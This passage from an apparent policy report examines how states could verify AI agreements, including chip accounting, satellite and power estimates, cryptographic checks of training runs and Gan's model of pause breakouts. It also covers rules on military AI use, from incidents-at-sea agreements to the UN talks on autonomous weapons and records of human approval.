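A careful cheat would choose whichever violation was hardest to detect. If inspectors could catch three of the four kinds 90% of the time and the fourth only 40%, they would catch this cheat about 40% of the time.

### Keeping accounts of chips

The most detailed plan for counting chips is Baker's, adapted from the way inspectors account for nuclear material. Every advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier. States would report the location of each chip, which would have to be in a declared factory, data centre or storage site, or in transit between them. Inspectors would monitor the output of chip factories, watch for unreported purchases of chip-making machines and confirm that companies had destroyed the chips they wrote off.

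At a data centre, inspectors would choose identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. If M chips out of N are missing, the number they have to check for a 90% chance of noticing is

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − M/N)

If 10,000 of a million listed chips are missing, the sample size n is about 230. If only 100 are missing, n is about 23,000. In an extreme case with 2.5 billion chips, Baker calculates that inspectors might have to examine 580,000 a year. That is only about four times the roughly 140,000 items he estimates the International Atomic Energy Agency examines each year.

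Sampling can only reveal that a listed chip is missing, so it can't detect chips that were never listed. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem. As far as Baker could find, no state ever diverted enough material for a bomb from a site under full safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities that routine inspections missed, and part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to declared ones. The discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991 led governments to give inspectors wider powers, although not every state accepted them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, inspectors learned of secret sites mostly or entirely through tips from intelligence agencies.

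A count of chips would be most reliable for new ones, which inspectors could follow from the factory. For the millions already sold, inspectors would have to start with whatever the owners declared. Powerful gaming graphics cards are another gap. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Leaving them out would make an agreement much easier to run, but some AI work would escape it.

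### Satellites and electricity

Outsiders already estimate the size of data centres without their owners' help. Epoch AI does this with satellite images, building permits and its knowledge of how companies build such sites. Cooling equipment is visible from above, and its size indicates how much heat the chips give off and therefore how much power they use. Dividing the total power by the power each chip needs gives a rough number of chips.

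These estimates change as evidence comes in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 the group cut its figure for Horinger from the equivalent of 89,000 H100s to 81,000, and its projection of the site's future size from 168,000 to 141,000.

Electricity use is a poor guide to computing capacity when the chips differ. Horinger uses about 18% as much power as Colossus 2 but has only 7% of its computing capacity, because its Huawei chips are less efficient. An analyst who assumed both sites had the same chips would overestimate Horinger's capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

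Satellites would also be less useful if developers could spread a large run over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that an agreement would have to cover small data centres too. They chose pessimistic assumptions so that their proposals would still work if conditions turned out badly.

### Checking what the chips did

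Knowing that a site has 32,000 chips doesn't tell an inspector what they computed last month. The owner could hand over its records, but they would contain the model weights and the training methods, which are the company's most valuable secrets. The 2025 studies describe ways to test the records without giving them to the other side. For a declared training run, the check would go roughly like this:

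1. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved file, called a cryptographic commitment, which doesn't reveal the contents.
2. Inspectors pick one interval at random. The developer sends the weights from its start, along with the data and code, to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard. The fingerprints prove that these are the original files.
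3. Computers there repeat part of the training and compare the result with the next saved file. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the comparison has to allow a small difference.
4. Inspectors add up the compute that all the declared work needed. They compare it with what the chips could have done, as estimated from power meters and other sensors on site.

Only the verdict leaves the neutral data centre. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), by one of the Oxford report's authors, argues that this improves on human inspectors because both sides can read the checking program line by line and make sure that it keeps only what it needs.

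The fourth step is harder at very large sites. In 90 days, a site as large as Colossus 2 could do about 3.6 × 10^27 operations. A 5% sensor error would leave 1.8 × 10^26 operations unexplained, which is more than the threshold for a declared run. Inspectors at the largest sites would need very accurate meters or a second kind of record.

That record could come from the chips themselves. Some already offer confidential computing, a feature that keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it and produces a signed statement of which program ran. It could also come from network taps, which would sit on the cables between chips and record the traffic. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres. Because taps don't need the most advanced manufacturing, rival states might be able to inspect them thoroughly or even make them together. A finished AI chip, by contrast, is too complex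 to inspect fully without destroying it.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

| Method | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Where large sites are, and roughly how big | In use |
| Intelligence work, whistleblowers and staff interviews | Hidden sites or false records | Possible now, but success depends on who talks |
| Chip accounts and random inspections | Whether declared chips are where they should be | A proposal based on nuclear practice |
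| Confidential computing | Which program ran on a chip | Available on leading chips, but probably not secure against a major state |
| Network taps and on-site sensors | Whether declared work matches the chips' activity | Parts exist; complete systems need development |
| Neutral data centre | Whether a record is genuine, without exposing it | A proposal |

The closest thing to a trial was a demonstration by OpenMined, a non-profit, with AISI and Anthropic. They agreed on a program and ran it on private data from several organisations without any organisation seeing another's data. Harack thinks the same approach could work today for commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it if the United States or China seriously tried to break it.

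Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check compliance: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect a determined state to get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They rated states' ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" in 2025 and only "limited" after the same five years.

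### A threshold that loses its meaning

A limit based on compute would weaken considerably over five years as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, rises about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations today. It leaves out improvements in chips, which would lower the numbers in the last column further.

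| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 |

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At a sixfold yearly gain, today's model would fall below that size within two years. That rate may not last, and the bottom row in particular is an extrapolation. But even a threefold yearly gain would cut the requirement more than 200-fold in five years.

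A threshold of 10^26 training operations may already be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders would have trouble choosing a better threshold.

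States could lower the threshold every year, but inspectors would then have to visit more and more places, eventually including university laboratories and small companies. States could also limit how many chips factories make. Baker and colleagues mention this as a costly way to gain time. They doubt that any state can keep a given capability from others forever, and see verification mainly as a way to watch the newest models while governments prepare defences.

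How much the efficiency problem matters depends on what the agreement is for. If the aim is to stop anyone from building a model with a dangerous ability, every gain in efficiency weakens a limit on compute. If each side mainly wants to know whether its rival is pulling ahead, compute stays useful as a measure for longer, because a developer with better methods and more chips will usually beat one with better methods alone. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Much of that research consists of small experiments, so monitoring total compute may work better than monitoring the size of a single run.

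Daley points to another weakness. Reasoning models can solve harder problems if they get more compute while running, so a model can gain abilities after its training ends.

### Three military cases

Limits on training compute would affect some military AI much more than others.

| Case | Rough amount of training | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier language model | 10^26 operations | 32,000 H100s for 90 days |
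| An open-weight model adapted for targeting | 6 × 10^20 | 100 H100s for about four hours |
| A drone's image recogniser | 3 × 10^19 | One H100 for about 21 hours |

The methods were designed for frontier models. Developing one requires a large site and, at most sites, weeks or months of work, so inspectors would have several chances to notice. But they could not tell from the number of operations whether the model was for military or civilian use.

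The second row assumes a model with a trillion weights and extra training on 100 million word fragments, using the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each fragment. Another developer has already done the initial training and published the weights. A limit on training would have to stop that developer from releasing them, and it can't affect models that are already public. An army running thousands of copies of its adapted model at once would still need a data centre, so inspectors might notice large-scale use, but they would probably miss a single headquarters running a few copies.

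For the drone, the estimate assumes a million images, each used 100 times, and about 3 × 10^11 operations per image, which gives a total more than three million times smaller than 10^26. Ordinary offices have enough computing power for that. Baker and colleagues concede that small models may often be enough for narrow military uses. Harack and colleagues say the technical and political obstacles are both worst for weapons.

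The reply to Kissinger and Allison therefore holds for leading language models, which have physical infrastructure that states could monitor, but not for the software that guides a drone to a car or a petrol station. Adapted models are harder to classify, because each depends on a huge data centre that may belong to another country and may have finished training the model years earlier.

### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

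Even a perfect count of chips would be of little use if it revealed a violation too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke an agreement to pause frontier AI. The paper is about frontier AI in general, not military systems. Gan chose most of the numbers to illustrate a scenario, and some of the main ones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a five-year pause.

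There are two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their models, but both keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months. If the follower then starts again in secret, its speed has two parts:

speed = own research + 0.106 × gap

The gap is the difference in capability between the two countries. The second term represents what the follower learns from the leader's existing work. This learning closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. It shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up even though it is only six months behind.

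If the follower waits before it cheats, it will have more chips, so its research will go faster and it will catch up sooner. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after 12 months of an honest pause, and to 5.74 months after 24, although neither country's models have improved. Gan counts the response window from the start of the breakout, so in this example the window equals the catch-up time.

A shorter window makes monitoring more expensive. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if it does, because the other then starts racing too. If inspectors would uncover a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, the chance that they find nothing in a window of w months is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

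3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Deterring cheating requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 0.0556. The window w must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If it is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country more than it gains from the agreement.

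| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would do better to race, for a payoff of 1.0, than to take on the burden of an agreement that works.

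That date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, it can't start at all. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme brings the date forward to month 10.9, and so does compute that doubles every three months. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, too fast for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, because pausing becomes more valuable.

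In this model, monitoring can deter cheating even if inspectors would usually fail to catch it. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that works has only a 32% chance of detecting a breakout in time, which is enough because a cheat has a lot to lose. A government that insisted on a 90% chance would need about six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2, far more than either side gains from the agreement.

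Gan assumes that every finding is true, which rules out false alarms. He counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the frozen frontier. In the same scenario, the leader would still reach the most advanced level first if it waited for the pause to end after three years, so the follower's temporary lead matters only if it can use that lead decisively in the meantime. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control.

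The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. A country can use chips it installs during a pause for a breakout, so a fixed gap between models gives less and less protection. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, close to the rate Gan assumes. An agreement that also limited the growth of compute would slow this loss of protection, which is a reason to count chips even if the agreement is mainly about models.

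### Better monitoring and better spying

Gan's monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. Daley thinks the loss of secrets may matter more than the expense, because the tools that detect a forbidden training run can also extract other information from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combining this information with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases might reveal when a new model is due or how fast the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis.

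Daley expects a feedback loop in which a state that fears spying shares less and its rival then demands more access. Opponents of the agreement within the rival state can use any remaining doubt to call for stricter checks, which increase the first state's fear of spying. Better AI makes both detection and spying more effective, so better monitoring could leave the two states with fewer agreements they would both accept.

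The neutral data centre is meant to break this loop. If it reports only whether a run passed or failed, the other side learns very little from each check. Daley accepts that cryptography can limit what a particular check reveals, but it can't limit what intelligence agencies work out from other sources or settle how much doubt a government should tolerate.

Daley's argument is stronger for records of what chips compute than for records of where they are. Baker and colleagues consider a data centre's location much less sensitive than the work it does, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets, so a government that expected its rival to sabotage its AI projects, as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, might hesitate to supply one.

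Military data centres are the hardest to open to inspectors. The Pentagon wants its own for training models on classified data. If an agreement exempted military data centres, each side could train its most sensitive models there without inspection. Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement might have to cover them. They advise states to keep AI facilities away from other secret equipment. They also want research on data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed locations after inspectors had checked them.

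The need for timely reports sharpens the conflict between monitoring and secrecy. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they can report it but can't warn anyone in time. He wants records to arrive during training. Colossus 2 could do 10^26 operations in two and a half days, so even weekly reports could come too late at a site of that size. Continuous reports would solve that problem, but they would also give the rival the most detailed picture of what the site does.

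## Rules on how military AI is used

A limit on use lets a state keep its equipment but restricts what it may do with it, unlike a limit on possession, which restricts what the state may own, as New START did for missiles. Rules on use can directly address whether a country's warships may fire without human approval, which inspectors could not determine even by counting every AI chip in the country.

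In some ways, limits on use suit software better than limits on possession. A drone's image-recognition software can also find a lost hiker, so few states would give it up, but they might agree not to let it pick targets in a city. Other states can also usually see when a weapon is used. They cannot see what software a drone carries, but a rival can see a warship fire a missile. However, a state that obeys such a rule still has everything it needs to break it. A navy can turn off the requirement for human approval in seconds, which leaves its rival no time to respond.

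India and China have a rule of this kind on their disputed border, where agreements from 1996 and 2005 discourage the use of firearms. In June 2020 their soldiers fought there with clubs and stones, although they had rifles available throughout, and at least 20 Indians and four Chinese were killed. In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre think the agreements didn't prevent the conflict but probably reduced the death toll.

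### Poison gas

In an 1899 declaration at The Hague, governments promised not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Germany could argue that this was allowed because a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain retaliated with chlorine five months later.

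The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed that loophole by banning any use of poison gas in war. It did not ban making or storing gas, and several powers reserved the right to answer a gas attack in kind. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany held large stocks but did not use them on the battlefield. Each could have gassed the other's cities, and gas would also have slowed their own troops. However, Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, against armies that could not retaliate. Iraq did the same to Iran in the 1980s.

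The ban on gas weapons held best between enemies who could punish each other. It also helped that victims recognise a gas attack at once, so detecting a violation doesn't require inspectors. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1966 that "no gas" is a simple line, while "some gas" would raise questions about how much and where. With military AI, the damage from a strike doesn't show whether an officer approved it or software chose it, and "no autonomy" can't serve as a simple line because ships' missile defences already fire automatically.

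### Incidents at sea

In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with two Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days. The two governments began discussing such encounters that year and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It required captains to keep their distance, signal their intentions and stop aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. In a 1985 article, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control" because serious incidents had become less common.

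Neither navy had to give up a ship or admit an inspector. Each wanted to avoid losing sailors in a collision, and a captain could see from the bridge whether the other ship was obeying. Admirals could also settle complaints in private, without embarrassing either government.

The United States and China signed similar agreements in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their ships and aircraft continued. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. China objects to American military surveillance near its coast at any distance, and safer encounters would make that surveillance easier to continue. The Soviet Union had its own fleet following American ships around the world, so it had more to gain from common rules than China does.

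CNAS sees an important advantage in rules on how autonomous systems behave, such as "stay 500 metres away". These are much easier to check than rules on how the software reaches its decisions, because a rival can watch a drone but can't read its code.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement covers the final decision, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. It would have changed nothing in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, because Stanislav Petrov and his superiors already controlled the decision. It would rule out a system that launches nuclear missiles automatically after an attack, but neither country is known to have one.

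In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help a government explain after an accident that its software had malfunctioned. It would be too slow for the standoff between the destroyer and the frigate, which lasts less than three minutes. It also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

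Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on television that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of the agreement. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes; in another, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions"; and in the third, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

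If a person had to take part in every military decision, the frigate's software could not return fire by itself. If the rule covered only the launch of major operations, it could, because returning fire at one destroyer is hardly a major operation. The weakest version of the rule would also allow the Russian drones that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because an operator apparently sent them there.

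Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. China's own account said that AI should stay "always under human control", a broader and vaguer phrase. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Without a text, officers in either navy have nothing to base orders on, and neither government can show that the other has violated the agreement. Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

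### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

Most governments want a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 members and restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

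In 2023 the members told a group of experts to draft elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised the draft after each session. Support for negotiating from that draft grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

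At the November review conference, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating rules, and about 100 countries wanted those rules to be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. On 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu calling this a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of a "watered-down mandate".

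Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave his personal account in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). He said Russia blocked the formal opening over the European Union's right to speak, so the whole week's work was informal. He also said the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were removed from the mandate at Russia's insistence.

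In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, resolutions on these weapons pass easily. They do not bind anyone.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The committee figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The last row comes from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

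Russia has opposed the resolutions from the start. The United States voted for the first one but refused to support the 2025 version, which warned of "an emerging arms race". *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, attributes the refusal to a wish to stay ahead of China and Russia.

The United States and Russia also opposed a 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear weapons (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The resolution demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems. This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

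The United States and China have both stopped endorsing the documents produced by a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. Both countries endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the document agreed in Seoul in 2024, which about 60 countries supported. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the document, and neither the United States nor China did. It was not binding, and its principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing.

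The petrol station strike illustrates what a treaty might change. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians. A rule that a person must choose each target would make the drones themselves illegal, whatever they hit. Since 2021, the Red Cross has recommended a narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people. But according to the investigators, the drones were looking for objects, so they might have complied with that ban and still killed three people. The Red Cross also wants to keep the remaining autonomous weapons away from places where civilians are present, which would have covered the petrol station. Outsiders could also check compliance with this rule, since the location of a strike is usually public.

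A treaty would bind Russia only if Russia joined it. Rauf expects that if the Geneva talks stay blocked, supporters may negotiate elsewhere, as Norway and others did to ban cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined that treaty, and in 2023 the United States supplied cluster bombs to Ukraine.

### Smaller steps, tested on real incidents

Horowitz and Scharre propose confidence-building measures, which make behaviour more predictable without limiting what a state may own. Their main model is the 1972 agreement, which needs updating for drones because it defines aircraft as manned. They suggest an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would set rules for how unmanned ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces, and provide for advance notice of deployments and a direct line between the armed forces. The table applies their ideas to past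 incidents and to the hypothetical standoff at sea.

| Measure | Incident | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for encounters with drones | A Russian fighter struck an American Reaper over the Black Sea in 2023 | The close passes would have broken an agreed rule, and video from the Reaper recorded one of them |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | Iran shot down an American drone in 2019 | Very little, because the two governments disagreed about whose airspace it was in |
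| Advance notice and a direct line | China seized an American underwater glider in 2016 | China could not have called it an "unidentified device", but might have taken it anyway |
| Markings or radio signals | The frigate's stray drone flew at the destroyer | The destroyer's officer might have held fire if he had trusted the signal |

An attacker could abuse markings by making a missile broadcast the signal of a harmless drone. CNAS accepts that states would need strong reasons to signal honestly, and adds that a signal people trust but misunderstand can be as dangerous as no signal. Operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, so a foreign crew would probably misunderstand them more often.

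A state could also announce how its machines will behave. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of declaring that an autonomous ship will fire back if fired upon. No fight would start if every navy adopted this policy and none let its machines shoot first. But in the standoff at sea, the destroyer fires at a drone and the frigate's software classifies the launch as an attack, so both captains could claim to have followed the policy. The declaration would have to define "being fired upon", and radar data that shows only a launch may not be enough to determine whether the definition has been met.

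States could also publish how they test military AI, agree on common testing standards or share civilian research on safety. These steps reveal few secrets, but if they work, they also make an enemy's weapons more reliable. A captain facing a rival ship in a standoff would want its software to be thoroughly tested, but would prefer it to fail if the two sides were at war.

CNAS suggests a promise that people will make every nuclear launch decision, and a ban on unmanned bombers, submarines and other reusable vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. The ban would not cover Russia's Poseidon torpedo, because it isn't reusable. The promise could have a drawback for a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for that case, and a state without one might feel more pressure to fire on a doubtful warning.

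Informal talks between experts from different countries, known as Track II dialogues, can continue when official talks stop because they are not binding. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) is close to this format. One author gives an American view and the other a Chinese view of steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. If experts like these had agreed on what "major" meant before Shenzhen, the two presidents could have used that definition.

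### Records of human approval

A rule that a person must approve each attack is hard to check because the requirement may be just a software setting, and a ship looks the same from outside whether the setting is on or off.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way round this in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on such weapons. Each weapon system would record every engagement, including what the operator saw and when they gave the order. The state would keep the record secret but immediately deposit its digital fingerprint with an international body. If someone later questioned a strike, the state would hand over that one record for comparison with the fingerprint.

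Inspectors could also ask for random samples of strike records. Suppose an armed force carries out 13,000 strikes, about as many as the United States reported against Iran, and 1% of them have no human approval. A sample of 100 records would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of including at least one of these, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance. The state could not easily leave a strike out of the records, because the people hit would know when and where it happened. They could ask for the record, and its absence would itself be evidence.

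But a fingerprint shows only that a record hasn't changed, and the record may have been false from the start. A state could have a program press the button, or feed the recorder an old video of an officer at a screen. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme therefore depends on equipment that the owner cannot tamper with, and on inspectors who can examine it without learning how the weapon works. Recovering any record made after launch would also require a radio link or a weapon that returns. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas and blew up on arrival, so they could have left a record of the launch but not of how the software chose its target.

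An accurate record may also show very little judgement. If an officer approves a name after 20 seconds, as one described doing in Gaza, the record confirms that a human was involved. It would at least show how long the approval took, and a rule could then set a minimum time. Armed forces would be reluctant to release even a few such records, because they reveal how well the sensors work and how staff pick targets.

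### Whether a promise can hold without inspectors

Critics of these rules argue that because nobody can verify compliance, the rules restrain only countries that keep their word. Horowitz and Scharre take this concern seriously, since a country that limits its military AI because it trusts a code of conduct gives an advantage to any rival that cheats. They think democracies are more exposed because they are more likely to keep agreements. The United States requires senior officials to approve lethal autonomous weapons before anyone uses them, but no treaty requires this safeguard, and the Cipher Brief mentions critics who fear that the speed of machine warfare could eliminate it.

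Defenders answer that several rules have lasted without inspectors because breaking them did the violator more harm than good. Some are close to self-enforcing. An army that kills prisoners gives enemy soldiers a reason not to surrender. Others depend on the threat of retaliation in kind, as the gas ban did in Europe. Suppose a navy would gain 10 points by secretly letting its software fire without approval, but would then lose 30 if its rival found out and did the same. It should keep the rule if the chance of discovery is above one in three. The use of poison gas was almost certain to be discovered, but the chance of discovering a changed software setting could be well below a third.

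Fear of accidents lowers the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating. If unapproved firing also brings an expected loss of 8 points from mistaken launches, the net gain is only 2, and a 7% chance of discovery is enough. The defenders' case is therefore strongest where automation is most dangerous to its owner, as with nuclear launches. Such rules are also the easiest to agree on, because most governments would follow them anyway. As CNAS notes, that makes cheating on a nuclear promise less harmful to the other side, but it also means that signing one changes little.

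In war, the gain from breaking a rule can outweigh any penalty. In 1930 the United States and other naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first bringing the crews to safety. A submarine had to surface to do that, which exposed it to attack. Within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered its submarines to sink Japanese merchant ships without warning. The Incidents at Sea Agreement never had to hold during a war, because the US and Soviet navies were at peace and both wanted to stay that way. A rule for how drones behave near a rival's warships would also apply between navies that are at peace and want to remain so, and captains on both sides would see if someone broke it.
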